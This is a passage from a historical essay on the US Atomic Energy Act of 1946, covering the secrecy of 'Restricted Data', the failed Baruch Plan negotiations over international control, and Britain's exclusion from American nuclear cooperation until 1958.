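She has committed no crime by thinking of the barrier. But if it is a useful invention, she must send the AEC a complete description within sixty days of finishing it or realising its use. She could apply for a patent instead, but the Patent Office would have to tell the AEC, and she would not get the patent if the barrier had no other use. At most she would receive an award, which the AEC could refuse to grant. Quist points out that, without a clearance, someone in her position might not even be allowed to keep her own work.

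The researcher would face the most legal risk if she published. To convict her, a prosecutor would have to show that she intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way. An article on better ways to enrich uranium, in a journal that foreigners read, might well satisfy the last test. She could ask the AEC whether her result was safe to publish, but it had no obvious way to explain an objection without confirming that she was right.

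If she had designed a better torpedo, the design would not be secret until an official with the authority to classify information examined it and decided that it met the criteria. Ordinary classification also applies only to information that the government owns or controls, so it would not normally cover a private inventor's notes. Restricted Data, by contrast, starts out secret and can be released only by an official decision, which is why people later called it "born classified" or "born secret." Quist explains the rule on the grounds that a new atomic discovery might matter so much to national security that control could not wait for an official to review it.

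Neither phrase appears in the Act, and it was unclear in 1946 whether Congress had meant to cover private citizens. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, calls the law vague on this point but says many people at the time read it as covering private bomb designs. Since 1998, Quist notes, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision came in 2001 and concerned a way of enriching uranium with lasers.

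### The Philadelphia Story

A real case much like the chemist's had begun before the Act passed. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists and other scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked. They had spent the war on radar and had neither worked on the Manhattan Project nor promised to keep its secrets. They deliberately took on subjects in which none of them was an expert. William Stephens, an assistant professor, led seminars based on prewar papers and the Smyth Report, and the group turned its notes into a textbook, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. In the introduction, they claimed that any physicist in the world could have worked out the same things.

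Chapter 11 dealt with the bomb itself. The Smyth Report had mentioned only the gun method, but the Pennsylvania group added a second, the "spherically symmetrical implosion" of a uranium-235 core. They had unknowingly described the principle of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The government treated even the word "implosion" as secret and did not declassify the idea until 1951.

The authors' publisher, McGraw-Hill, sent the manuscript to two reviewers, who warned that parts of it were probably classified. The authors held a press conference to denounce censorship, then agreed to send the book to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, saw that the Army could ask the authors to drop everything about how to assemble the bomb, but that any more precise request would reveal which of their guesses were right. He urged the War Department to say that the book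 did not involve the project's work and make no other comment.

But in July 1946 William Hutchinson, the head of Groves's declassification office, went to Philadelphia and accused Stephens and his coauthors of having seen secret reports, arguing that they could not otherwise have known the rate of plutonium production. Stephens replied that the figure came from Bohr, as quoted in the *New York Times*, and that "implosion" was in the dictionary. Hutchinson was willing to accept a rewritten section, but Groves wanted it removed. The coauthors agreed to cut it if Groves would write them a letter saying that they were not under suspicion. They cut the section, but Groves declined to write the letter.

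When the AEC took over in January 1947, it inherited the manuscript. William Parsons, the naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, read the original chapter and thought it flagrantly violated the new law. He feared that the commissioners could be liable if they allowed its publication. The commissioners called the affair the Philadelphia Story, after the film comedy. If the deleted pages were Restricted Data, someone had to recover the thirty or forty copies already in circulation, and the publisher had lost the list of who had them. An FBI agent asked Stephens to write down the names from memory, but Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to the people he listed.

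The book came out in late 1948, and chapter 11 gave no details of bomb design. By then its contents were out of date, and Wellerstein found no evidence that anyone reviewed it.

The episode is good evidence that outsiders could work out the central idea of a secret design within months from public sources, but weaker evidence that they could have built the device. The passage described implosion in a simplified form, and the wartime laboratory had needed enormous resources to make it work. Parsons suspected that the group had tested its guesses on former Los Alamos physicists by watching how they reacted. He offered no proof, but many such physicists were back at universities in 1945 and 1946, so the possibility is hard to exclude. The deletion did not keep implosion from the Soviet Union, because Fuchs had already described it to the Soviets in far more detail.

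Bradbury's advice outlasted Groves's. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's later book on nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) explains why the AEC settled on "no comment" as its usual answer to private speculation. Censoring an article would confirm that it contained real secrets, and approving one would seem to confirm what it said. The government first took a publisher to court over Restricted Data in 1979.

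### The case for the monopoly

Congress refused to treat atomic energy like any other industry because legislators concluded, according to Quist, that weapons, power and atomic science were largely inseparable. This conclusion had a basis in physics. The same reactor can produce electricity and plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for bombs. A company free to develop civilian power without restriction would therefore have acquired much of what it needed to make a weapon.

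The public had paid for the plants, while a few contractors had gained experience that no competitor could match. Selling the plants to those contractors would also have turned a public investment into a private monopoly. Even for the civilian uses it allowed, the Act required the AEC to refuse a licence, or attach conditions to it, if the licensee's activities might help to create a monopoly.

Civilian control was a real achievement, since the most likely alternative in 1945 was a commission that military officers could have run. It proved less durable for the weapons themselves. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that from Eisenhower's presidency onward the military gained custody of nearly every weapon in the stockpile, although it still needed the president's authority to use them. The Act set no rules for how a president should decide whether to use the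 bomb.

These arguments are much stronger for government ownership than for the secrecy rule. A government that owns every enrichment plant and every gram of plutonium already makes it very hard for a private citizen to build a bomb, whatever the citizen knows. Secrecy was mainly useful against foreign governments, which could build their own plants. Shapin is right that many politicians thought other countries could build a bomb only if American secrets leaked, and that scientists had told them otherwise. But he understates the Act's sections on ownership, which were as sweeping as its section on information, when he writes that the Act enshrined the idea that knowledge needed guarding and material did not.

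Congress regarded the arrangement as provisional. It wrote in the Act's opening section that nobody could yet tell how atomic energy would affect society, and that any law on the subject would need revision. Under Section 8, if the United States joined an international agreement on atomic energy, any conflicting part of the Act would lose its force. Such an agreement was a real possibility in the summer of 1946, because American and Soviet diplomats were already negotiating over one at the United Nations.

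## Plans for international control and the Soviet objections, 1944–1949

Allied leaders heard the idea of placing nuclear technology under an international body before the bomb existed. Bohr warned Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August of an arms race, and he wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's summary, the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July called for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. It did not specify how compliance would be checked or what would happen to uranium and existing plants. Neither leader took up the proposal.

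The United States adopted the idea of international control after Hiroshima. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed to it in Moscow in December. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a congressional study of the negotiations, the Americans wanted the commission to proceed by stages, each building confidence before the next began. The Soviets accepted this in return for placing the commission under the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a decision. The General Assembly created the commission in January 1946 without a dissenting vote, but the stages and the veto later caused much of the deadlock.

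### Why inspection would not be enough

Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee, led by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants: Oppenheimer, Lilienthal (who would soon head the AEC), and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and finished in under eight weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) presented the result, which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

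The five consultants first considered the solution most people had in mind, and all of them rejected it. Under that plan, countries would promise not to make bombs but keep their own reactors and enrichment plants, and international inspectors would visit to check that they kept the promise.

Inspection would have been difficult because the same plants can serve power stations and bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner meant to do with the product. Experts estimated that a single barrier plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as instruments and accounts, and keep track of where scientists worked.

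Barnard and colleagues doubted that anyone could recruit such an inspection force. Inspectors cannot look for a factory if they have never heard of the principle it uses, so they would need to know at least as much as the people trying to evade them. They could keep up only by doing research themselves. But able scientists would not want to spend their careers auditing accounts and looking for bad faith. Barnard and colleagues compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. Foreigners with special privileges asking questions in mines and factories would also cause resentment, in America as much as anywhere else.

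The consultants gave most weight to national rivalry. Under an inspection agreement, each country could still build up the ore, plants and skills it would need to make bombs quickly if the agreement failed. Every government would fear that another was cheating, and would therefore have a strong reason to start a secret programme.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants proposed to transfer dangerous nuclear activities from nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 from it, and making the weapon itself.

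| Activity | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, with less strictness, thorium | The Authority |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Countries and private bodies, under licence |
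| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Countries and private bodies, under licence and closer supervision |

This division would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could legally mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its ore was for, and so would an unauthorised plutonium reactor. A government that wanted a secret bomb would have to hide a series of forbidden operations, from mining uranium to building the weapon.

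Large-scale inspection would then be necessary only for raw materials. The Authority's engineers would learn much of what else they needed to know while running its plants and advising the operators of licensed reactors. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to let them in.

The scheme depended on two technical assumptions. One was that rich uranium deposits were rare enough for the Authority to control. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. The other was that fissionable material could be denatured, meaning mixed with something that would spoil it for bombs but not for reactors. Barnard and colleagues thought a country would need two or three years to turn the denatured fuel of one power reactor into a few weapons. Without denaturing,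 they could not have left power reactors to national governments.

Doubts about denaturing arose almost immediately. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, says that Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is technically impossible. That claim is too sweeping for uranium, since uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again. Plutonium has proved much harder to denature.

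### What would happen if a country seized the plants

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country where they stood, and United Nations guards would have been little more than a token. The consultants therefore wanted the charter to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a decisive share.

If a government seized the reactors and plutonium on its territory, it could hardly hide the seizure, and other countries would have no doubt about what it intended. They could take over the plants on their own soil and start making bombs too. Because the Authority would keep its stocks small and, where possible, denatured, the government that moved first would still need time to produce weapons. Wu writes that Acheson and Conant described the plan mainly as a "warning device." It would have protected against a surprise attack with secretly made bombs,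 but countries would still have raced to build bombs after a seizure.

The balance also required a large American concession. All the big plants were in the United States, so the Authority would have had to build others abroad, including in the Soviet Union. If the Soviet government had seized those on its territory, it would have gained the means to make plutonium and enriched uranium, which its own engineers were struggling to produce.

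The Americans did not intend to give up their monopoly quickly. The consultants had not wanted to discuss a timetable, because they thought it would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, but Bush, Conant and Groves insisted. Bush argued that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, so giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets stronger.

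The consultants reluctantly added a section on the transition. The Authority would take control of raw materials first, and the United States would decide later when to stop making bombs. They wrote that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still be in a favourable position. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first discussions might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

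### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, to present the American plan. Senators trusted Baruch, who had promised them in writing that he would not agree to any treaty or disclosures without safeguards. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals, and the version he presented to the commission on 14 June 1946 differed from the consultants' in several ways.

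The most disputed change concerned punishment. Gosling notes that the consultants had deliberately avoided enforcement and the veto. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister to his government, lists the offences as illegal possession of a bomb or of material suitable for one, seizure of the Authority's property, wilful interference with its work, and dangerous projects without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the penalties could extend to atomic attack.

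They also consider the veto almost worthless strategically. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, and a Security Council vote would not decide whether the United States went to war. Baruch's demand therefore had little practical use, and it let the Soviets present themselves as defenders of the United Nations' own rules.

Baruch also retreated from international ownership of mines. A mining engineer on his team thought the consultants' plan was too difficult, and mining executives lobbied against it. Baruch proposed instead that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer term that would let national and private companies keep mining under its control. He warned that the public overestimated denaturing, and he insisted that the Authority's staff be free to enter and leave every country. These changes put more weight on inspection,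 although Acheson had told Baruch's deputy that the Soviets would not accept inspection as the main safeguard.

Under Baruch's timetable, the United States would give up its bombs only after the Authority was working. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the condition as the Authority's ability to ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Baruch said that a country with a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it" (text published by the American Institute in Taiwan).

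A survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union, would come first. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto," because the Americans would give up little in the early stages and could withdraw without losing much. The American position had hardened since December, when the State Department's proposal in Moscow had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

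### The Gromyko plan and the Soviet case

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that kept the veto and reversed the order. Countries would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons, and destroy any they had within three months. Each would pass laws to punish violators. One committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information, and another would work out how to ensure that countries complied.

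Critics took the plan to mean that governments would police themselves. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting in July that they had misunderstood him and that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But with the veto in place, the Council could not have imposed them on the Soviet Union or the United States.

The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan were more substantial than the Soviet counterproposal. In the plan's first stage, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and inspectors and reveal its uranium deposits. The United States would have revealed much less new information, because the Smyth Report had already described its main plants. Meanwhile, the United States could have kept its bombs and built more. If the Americans had then withdrawn, they would have had an arsenal and a map of Soviet uranium,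 and the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy without gaining a bomb.

The Soviets also had reason to fear being outvoted. The Authority would have decided where to put reactors and which national projects to license. Western governments and their friends then dominated the United Nations, and of the other eleven countries on the commission, only Poland sided with the Soviet Union. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable." He argued that it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs and make arbitrary decisions about matters that belonged to its government. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, said the whole plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly.

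The Soviet government also had a less public reason to keep inspectors out. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought it saw Western ignorance of its postwar weakness as one of its greatest diplomatic assets.

The Americans replied that a ban without verification was unsafe. It would have eliminated the only atomic bombs known to exist and left no way to find out whether another country was building its own. OSTI's *international control*, part of the US Energy Department's history of the Manhattan Project, adds that American leaders saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and would not give up their deterrent without adequate controls.

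Their suspicion was correct. When Gromyko proposed the ban, Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was ten months old. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk first. The convention would have disarmed the United States by a fixed date, but left a committee that had not yet met to work out how to check on Soviet plants.

### Stalin's cables and the December vote

Soviet records opened since then partly show what Stalin wanted from the talks. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* presents cables between him and Molotov, with commentary by Holloway. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November Molotov reported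 that the Americans were attacking Soviet disarmament proposals for leaving out control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved within two days.

The exchange shows that Stalin followed the negotiations closely and would endorse inspection in principle when leaving it out became embarrassing, but not that he was ready to admit inspectors to his own plants. Holloway is not sure that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Some forty years later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was writing with hindsight, but the crash programme supports his conclusion.

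In New York, the commission's scientists had meanwhile reported that they found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. They did not address whether governments would accept it. Their Soviet colleague called the conclusion hypothetical because it rested on incomplete information. His objection was reasonable, since most of the information came from the Smyth and Acheson-Lilienthal reports and the Americans were still keeping a great deal secret. Truman also signed the 1946 Act during the talks, and Wu suggests that its restrictions on information may have made other governments doubt that the United States intended to share what it knew.

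Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. Ten members of the commission voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a news story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko had again demanded an early ban that morning, but the majority wanted any ban to be part of a wider control treaty. The commission could only make recommendations for the Security Council to act on, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. Baruch resigned, and in March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the commission.

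### Soviet inspection offers and the end of the talks

In the later negotiations the Soviets offered periodic inspections of the plants a country declared. They would not let inspectors stay permanently, and they said almost nothing about finding hidden plants. American officials thought the offer amounted mainly to bookkeeping. It was still a change from July 1946, when Gromyko had called inspection incompatible with national sovereignty.

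The majority tried to meet some of the Soviet concerns without giving up international ownership. In its second report, of September 1947, the commission described the Authority as a trustee for the countries that signed the treaty. It wanted the treaty to settle how the plants would be distributed, so that the Authority's staff could not decide this alone. It also made 21 proposals on the powers of inspectors and the limits on those powers, including when inspectors would need a warrant. The Soviet Union voted against the report because it still rejected international ownership. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, did not consider the report.

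In May 1948 the commission declared an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports. At the UN Security Council, Dmitry Manuilsky of Soviet Ukraine accused the Americans of trying to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on eliminating atomic weapons. That autumn the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and insisted that the talks continue.

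Delegates also discussed quotas on each country's production of atomic materials. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, includes a November 1948 directive telling Soviet diplomats that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

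### Whether agreement was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They point to growing mistrust, conflicting interests around the world and very different expectations of what an agreement would do. They argue that by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviets were doing much the same while trying to learn about the American programme. They acknowledge that their account relies mostly on work about the United States, because historians have written less about the Soviet side. The cables that Holloway discusses fit their conclusion.

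International control would probably have failed even without Baruch's changes. He made the plan harsher, and a different negotiator might have left the veto alone. But the Soviets also rejected international ownership, the foundation of the consultants' plan, and Stalin had ordered his bomb before either version existed. The Senate was also very unlikely to approve the Gromyko plan, which required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet plants.

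Some American officials also felt little urgency because they expected the monopoly to last. According to a note that Wu cites, Byrnes told Baruch that the Soviets did not know much about atomic energy. Conant had learned nothing about their work on a visit to Russia, so "the assumption is that they know nothing." But the Soviet government was so secretive that Conant's failure to learn anything was poor evidence of their ignorance, and Fuchs had already told Moscow a great deal.

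Bohr wanted the United States to approach the Soviet Union in 1944, while the two were still allies and before Stalin began his crash programme or the United States had bombs to protect. That was the most plausible missed opportunity, though not a very strong one, because Stalin already knew of the American project through his spies and Bohr had not worked out how either country could verify what the other was doing.

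Inspection of national plants eventually became normal. By 1972, Wu notes, the International Atomic Energy Agency was sending out specialists in accounting for nuclear materials, who concentrated on how countries processed and used their fuel. The consultants of 1946 had thought inspection hopeless as the only safeguard. But they were trying to ensure that no country had atomic bombs, while the agency's inspectors have worked at a time when several governments kept theirs.

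The talks failed to produce international safeguards, so the 1946 Act's ban on sharing industrial information with other countries stayed in force, even for America's wartime partners such as Britain.

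## Britain and other allies after the American cutoff, 1943–1960

The ban on sharing hurt Britain most, which had been planning a bomb before the United States took the idea seriously. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, advised Churchill that the project had become too large for wartime Britain and that its staff and design work should move to America. The British Academy's *Chronology* of British nuclear policy records that the first members of a 19-person British team reached Los Alamos in December 1943.

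### What Britain thought it had secured

Two secret documents set out what Britain would get in return. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that their countries would never use the bomb against each other. They also agreed not to use it against anyone else, or share information about it with third parties, without each other's consent. According to the preamble, which Atomic Archive reproduces, building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Because the United States was paying for most of the plants, Churchill let Roosevelt decide what share of any postwar industrial benefits Britain should have.

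The agreement was less generous about information than the British later implied. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, quotes the relevant clauses. Scientists working on the same problems could exchange everything. The two governments would share information about designing, building and running large plants only under special arrangements, and only if it helped to finish the bomb sooner.

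The second document, a note that Roosevelt and Churchill initialled in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, went further. It promised "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both governments agreed to end it. When Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill's covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, came with a photograph of the note and is in the State Department's published records.

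Britain exercised its right of consent once. *The Nuclear Certificate*, from the British Academy, reports that on 1 July 1945 Churchill initialled his approval for using the bomb on Japan, and that his representative recorded it in Washington three days later.

### The cutoff before the Act

American officials stopped supplying information before Congress made it illegal. Clement Attlee replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945. According to Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a 1956 press report, Attlee said that when the war ended the Americans told Britain the supply must stop until the governments made new arrangements. He went to Washington that November, where he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation."

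Britain and the United States did not agree on what the memorandum meant. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and asked for American help. Truman replied that he had meant to share basic science and had never intended to supply plant designs. Attlee complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on ore, where they gained, but not on information. He also asked King to support his reading of the memorandum, but US State Department records show that King avoided giving an interpretation. The talks broke down in April 1946, more than three months before Truman signed the Act.

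Congress knew almost nothing of this history when it voted. The British MP Raymond Blackburn had described parts of the Quebec Agreement in the House of Commons in October 1945, and reporters questioned Truman about it the next day. Truman said the three countries were equal partners, but the terms stayed secret. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, recounts that leading senators learned the terms only in May 1947. The AEC told the Joint Committee that half of the Congo's ore was going to Britain. A week later Acheson revealed that Roosevelt had promised not to use the bomb without British consent. Vandenberg and another Republican senator, Bourke Hickenlooper, were outraged.

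McMahon reacted differently when Churchill showed him the agreement in January 1952. According to Hansard (1954), the record of British parliamentary debates, Churchill told the Commons that McMahon had said at once that there would have been no McMahon Act if his committee had seen it. Churchill blamed Attlee for not showing it to the Americans in time. Attlee answered that he had no reason to suspect the Truman administration of hiding it from senators.

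McMahon probably overstated what disclosure would have done. Congress wanted a law to control atomic energy at home whatever Roosevelt had promised Britain, so Britain could have hoped for an exemption at most. The senators' anger in 1947 suggests that the consent clause might have made even an exemption harder to get. And an exemption would not have obliged Truman to hand over plant designs, which he had already refused to do.

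### The British decision

Attlee began planning for a British bomb within weeks of taking office. In August 1945 he told GEN 75, a small committee of ministers, that Britain would have to answer an atomic attack on London with one on another great city. In December the committee approved a plutonium reactor at Windscale in north-west England.

In October 1946, GEN 75 discussed building a plant to enrich uranium. Two economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, said the country could not afford the plant, which would cost £30–40 million over five years. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted on having a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it," and won. The official minutes omit the phrase. Sir Michael Perrin, an adviser who was at the meeting, recalled it on television 36 years later, in 1982, so the wording may not be exact.

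On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers met as a new committee, GEN 163, and approved work on atomic weapons. The committee never met again. Dalton and Cripps were not there, and History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay from the British government's historians, says their absence was no coincidence. Parliament heard nothing until May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned atomic weapons in passing and declined to say more.

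Bevin had practical reasons for wanting the bomb, besides prestige. He was negotiating the postwar settlement with Soviet diplomats and despaired of their refusal to compromise. NATO was still more than two years away, so no treaty committed the United States to defend Britain with American bombs. He and Attlee also resented American advice not to put plants in Britain, where the Americans argued they would be insecure and would complicate the talks on international control. Attlee wrote to Bevin in November 1946 that Britain should not let the Americans think it could not manage without them.

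### Ore for information

The United States resumed negotiations with Britain because it was short of uranium. The two countries had split new ore equally since July 1946. Britain had no large plants running yet, so its share piled up. In 1947 the AEC calculated that without Britain's ore, its own plants could operate at only a fraction of their capacity.

Vandenberg and Hickenlooper wanted to make Britain give up its ore in return for economic aid. The diplomat George Kennan warned that such a trade, if it became public, could wreck both the aid programme and the chance of a uranium agreement. The administration decided to keep the two issues apart, but did not do so entirely. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Vandenberg warned at a meeting in November 1947 that he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed. When the talks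 opened in December, Robert Lovett, Acheson's successor at the State Department, told the British that Congress might intervene unless the governments settled their differences.

The Act's rules on information were the other obstacle. Herbert Marks, the AEC's lawyer, pointed out that the AEC had to control Restricted Data to protect the "common defense and security," and argued that the law therefore allowed an exchange if it made America safer. He was less confident about relying on the clause that encouraged scientific exchange. In the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he cautioned that Congress had written it mainly to govern declassification, not to authorise secret exchanges with allies.

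The three governments reached an agreement on 7 January 1948. They called it a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement, which meant that the Senate did not have to approve it. Britain gave up its right of consent over the bomb, and the president no longer had a say over Britain's industrial use of atomic energy. The United States got all of the Congo's uranium production for two years and the right to draw on most of Britain's stock of some 3,200 tons, although the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any of it.

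In return Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, including health and safety, extraction chemistry and the design of natural-uranium power reactors. None of the areas covered weapons. Lovett told the Joint Committee in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948) that the exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor." He was trying to win over suspicious senators, but Arneson later confirmed that the Americans had shared less than Britain wanted.

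AEC staff who visited Britain that summer concluded that its plutonium was meant for weapons. Lovett already knew this, because the British had told the State Department in March through Maclean, the diplomat and Soviet agent. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) record that American officials decided at a July meeting to leave the arrangement alone. Lovett thought they might later persuade Britain to keep its bombs in Canada.

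### The American security case and Fuchs

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had opposed atomic plants in Britain even though they expected it to be an ally in any future war. Plants there would be closer to the enemy and would need stocks of ore that an invader could seize. The Chiefs also preferred to turn scarce uranium into bomb material in America, where it would be available at once in an emergency.

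The Americans also had reason to distrust British security. Nunn May, a British scientist, had already passed on what he learned in the joint project. Fuchs, another spy, was a British delegate in November 1947 when American, British and Canadian officials met in Washington to agree on what they could declassify. The AEC used the meeting to find out informally what else the British wanted to know.

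Fuchs's exposure in early 1950 ended a new attempt at cooperation begun the previous autumn. Bennett (2020), in *What's the Context?*, notes that the British and American governments also disagreed on wider foreign policy. Congress had been hostile to cooperation well before the Fuchs case. In July 1949, according to the US State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949), Hickenlooper called any plan to give away American secrets "offensive," and Millikin said the United States held all the aces.

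The 1946 Act came too late to stop Fuchs's wartime disclosures, but he was a senior scientist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, until his arrest. If the Americans had kept sharing their weapons work with Britain, he might well have passed that on too. This is the best security argument for the cutoff, although the officials who imposed it did not know he was a spy.

### From Monte Bello to the 1958 agreement

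Britain exploded its first bomb on 3 October 1952 in the Monte Bello Islands, off Australia, but it still had no access to American weapons information. In April 1954 Churchill, prime minister again, told the Commons that the first authoritative account of America's 1952 hydrogen bomb test had come from a congressman's speech in Chicago, and that the facts in it had astonished him. He said Britain could only use "friendly persuasion" to learn more.

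His cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb that July. The first British thermonuclear test, in May 1957, produced less than a third of the intended energy. President Eisenhower nevertheless agreed in October to seek a change in the law, two weeks before a second design succeeded. Congress repealed the relevant restrictions in June 1958, and by August the two countries had an agreement that again covered weapons.

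Nobody has reliably estimated how much the separation cost Britain. Attlee's government spent about £100 million on the bomb and hid the spending from Parliament so well that Churchill was amazed when he returned to office in 1951. Only part of that spending duplicated American work, because Britain would have wanted some plants of its own even with American help. Roger Makins, a British diplomat, told Acheson in 1947 that American data was not indispensable but would save time, money and effort on problems the Americans had already solved. The separation also hurt the Americans, leaving their plants short of ore and putting them out of touch with British research. Bush argued for an exchange partly because he wanted to know what the British were doing.

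In return Britain got weapons that it could build and use without American permission, but it did not regain its say over American ones. *Great Britain, the United States, and consultation* (Jones 2011) describes how British governments pressed for a formal promise of consultation before any use of the bomb, while the Americans insisted on deciding alone. Britain also soon came to depend on the United States for the means of delivery. In 1960 it abandoned its own Blue Streak rocket and decided to buy an American missile, Skybolt, to carry British warheads.

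### Did exclusion slow proliferation?

The cutoff probably slowed Britain, but it is hard to estimate by how much. Nearly six years passed between the GEN 163 meeting and the first test, and the cutoff accounts for only some of that time. Kenneth Younger, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that concentrating the wartime work in North America had left Britain without production facilities, which it then had to create (Hansard, 1951). Britain also had far less money than the United States. But its scientists had come home from Los Alamos already knowing much of what they needed.

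The delay also did little for American security, except by keeping information from Fuchs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years before Britain did. McMahon himself said in 1952 that a British bomb would help keep the peace by adding to the West's power to deter attack.

### Did it push allies into national programmes?

For Britain, exclusion strengthened a decision that was already likely. GEN 75 approved Windscale before Congress passed the Act, and nobody objected when Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that everyone agreed Britain should make atomic bombs. But by then the Americans had stopped sharing information, and a real partnership might have led Britain to accept a smaller programme, or one based in North America. At a meeting in 1947, Forrestal, the American defence secretary, believed that giving the British information would keep them from building their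 own plants. Hewlett and Duncan note that nobody at the meeting suggested that the British wanted the information in order to build those plants.

Canada is the best evidence that exclusion was not enough to make a country build a bomb. It had uranium, a reactor and scientists from the wartime project, and the 1946 Act applied to it as it did to Britain. But it developed atomic energy successfully and never built a bomb. Canada probably felt less need for one, since the United States could hardly ignore an attack on its neighbour and Canada had no great-power position to defend.

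France had less to lose from the Act than Britain, because the Quebec Agreement had shut it out since 1943 and nobody had promised it a share. Charles de Gaulle's government founded a French atomic energy commission in October 1945, before the Act passed. The defeat in Indochina in 1954 and the Suez crisis of 1956 made a national bomb more attractive. During the Suez crisis, the Soviet premier threatened France and Britain with rockets while the United States pressed both to withdraw. In April 1958 the French government ordered preparations for a test, and France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. Indochina and Suez explain the French decision better than American secrecy does, although secrecy confirmed the view that France could not depend on its allies.

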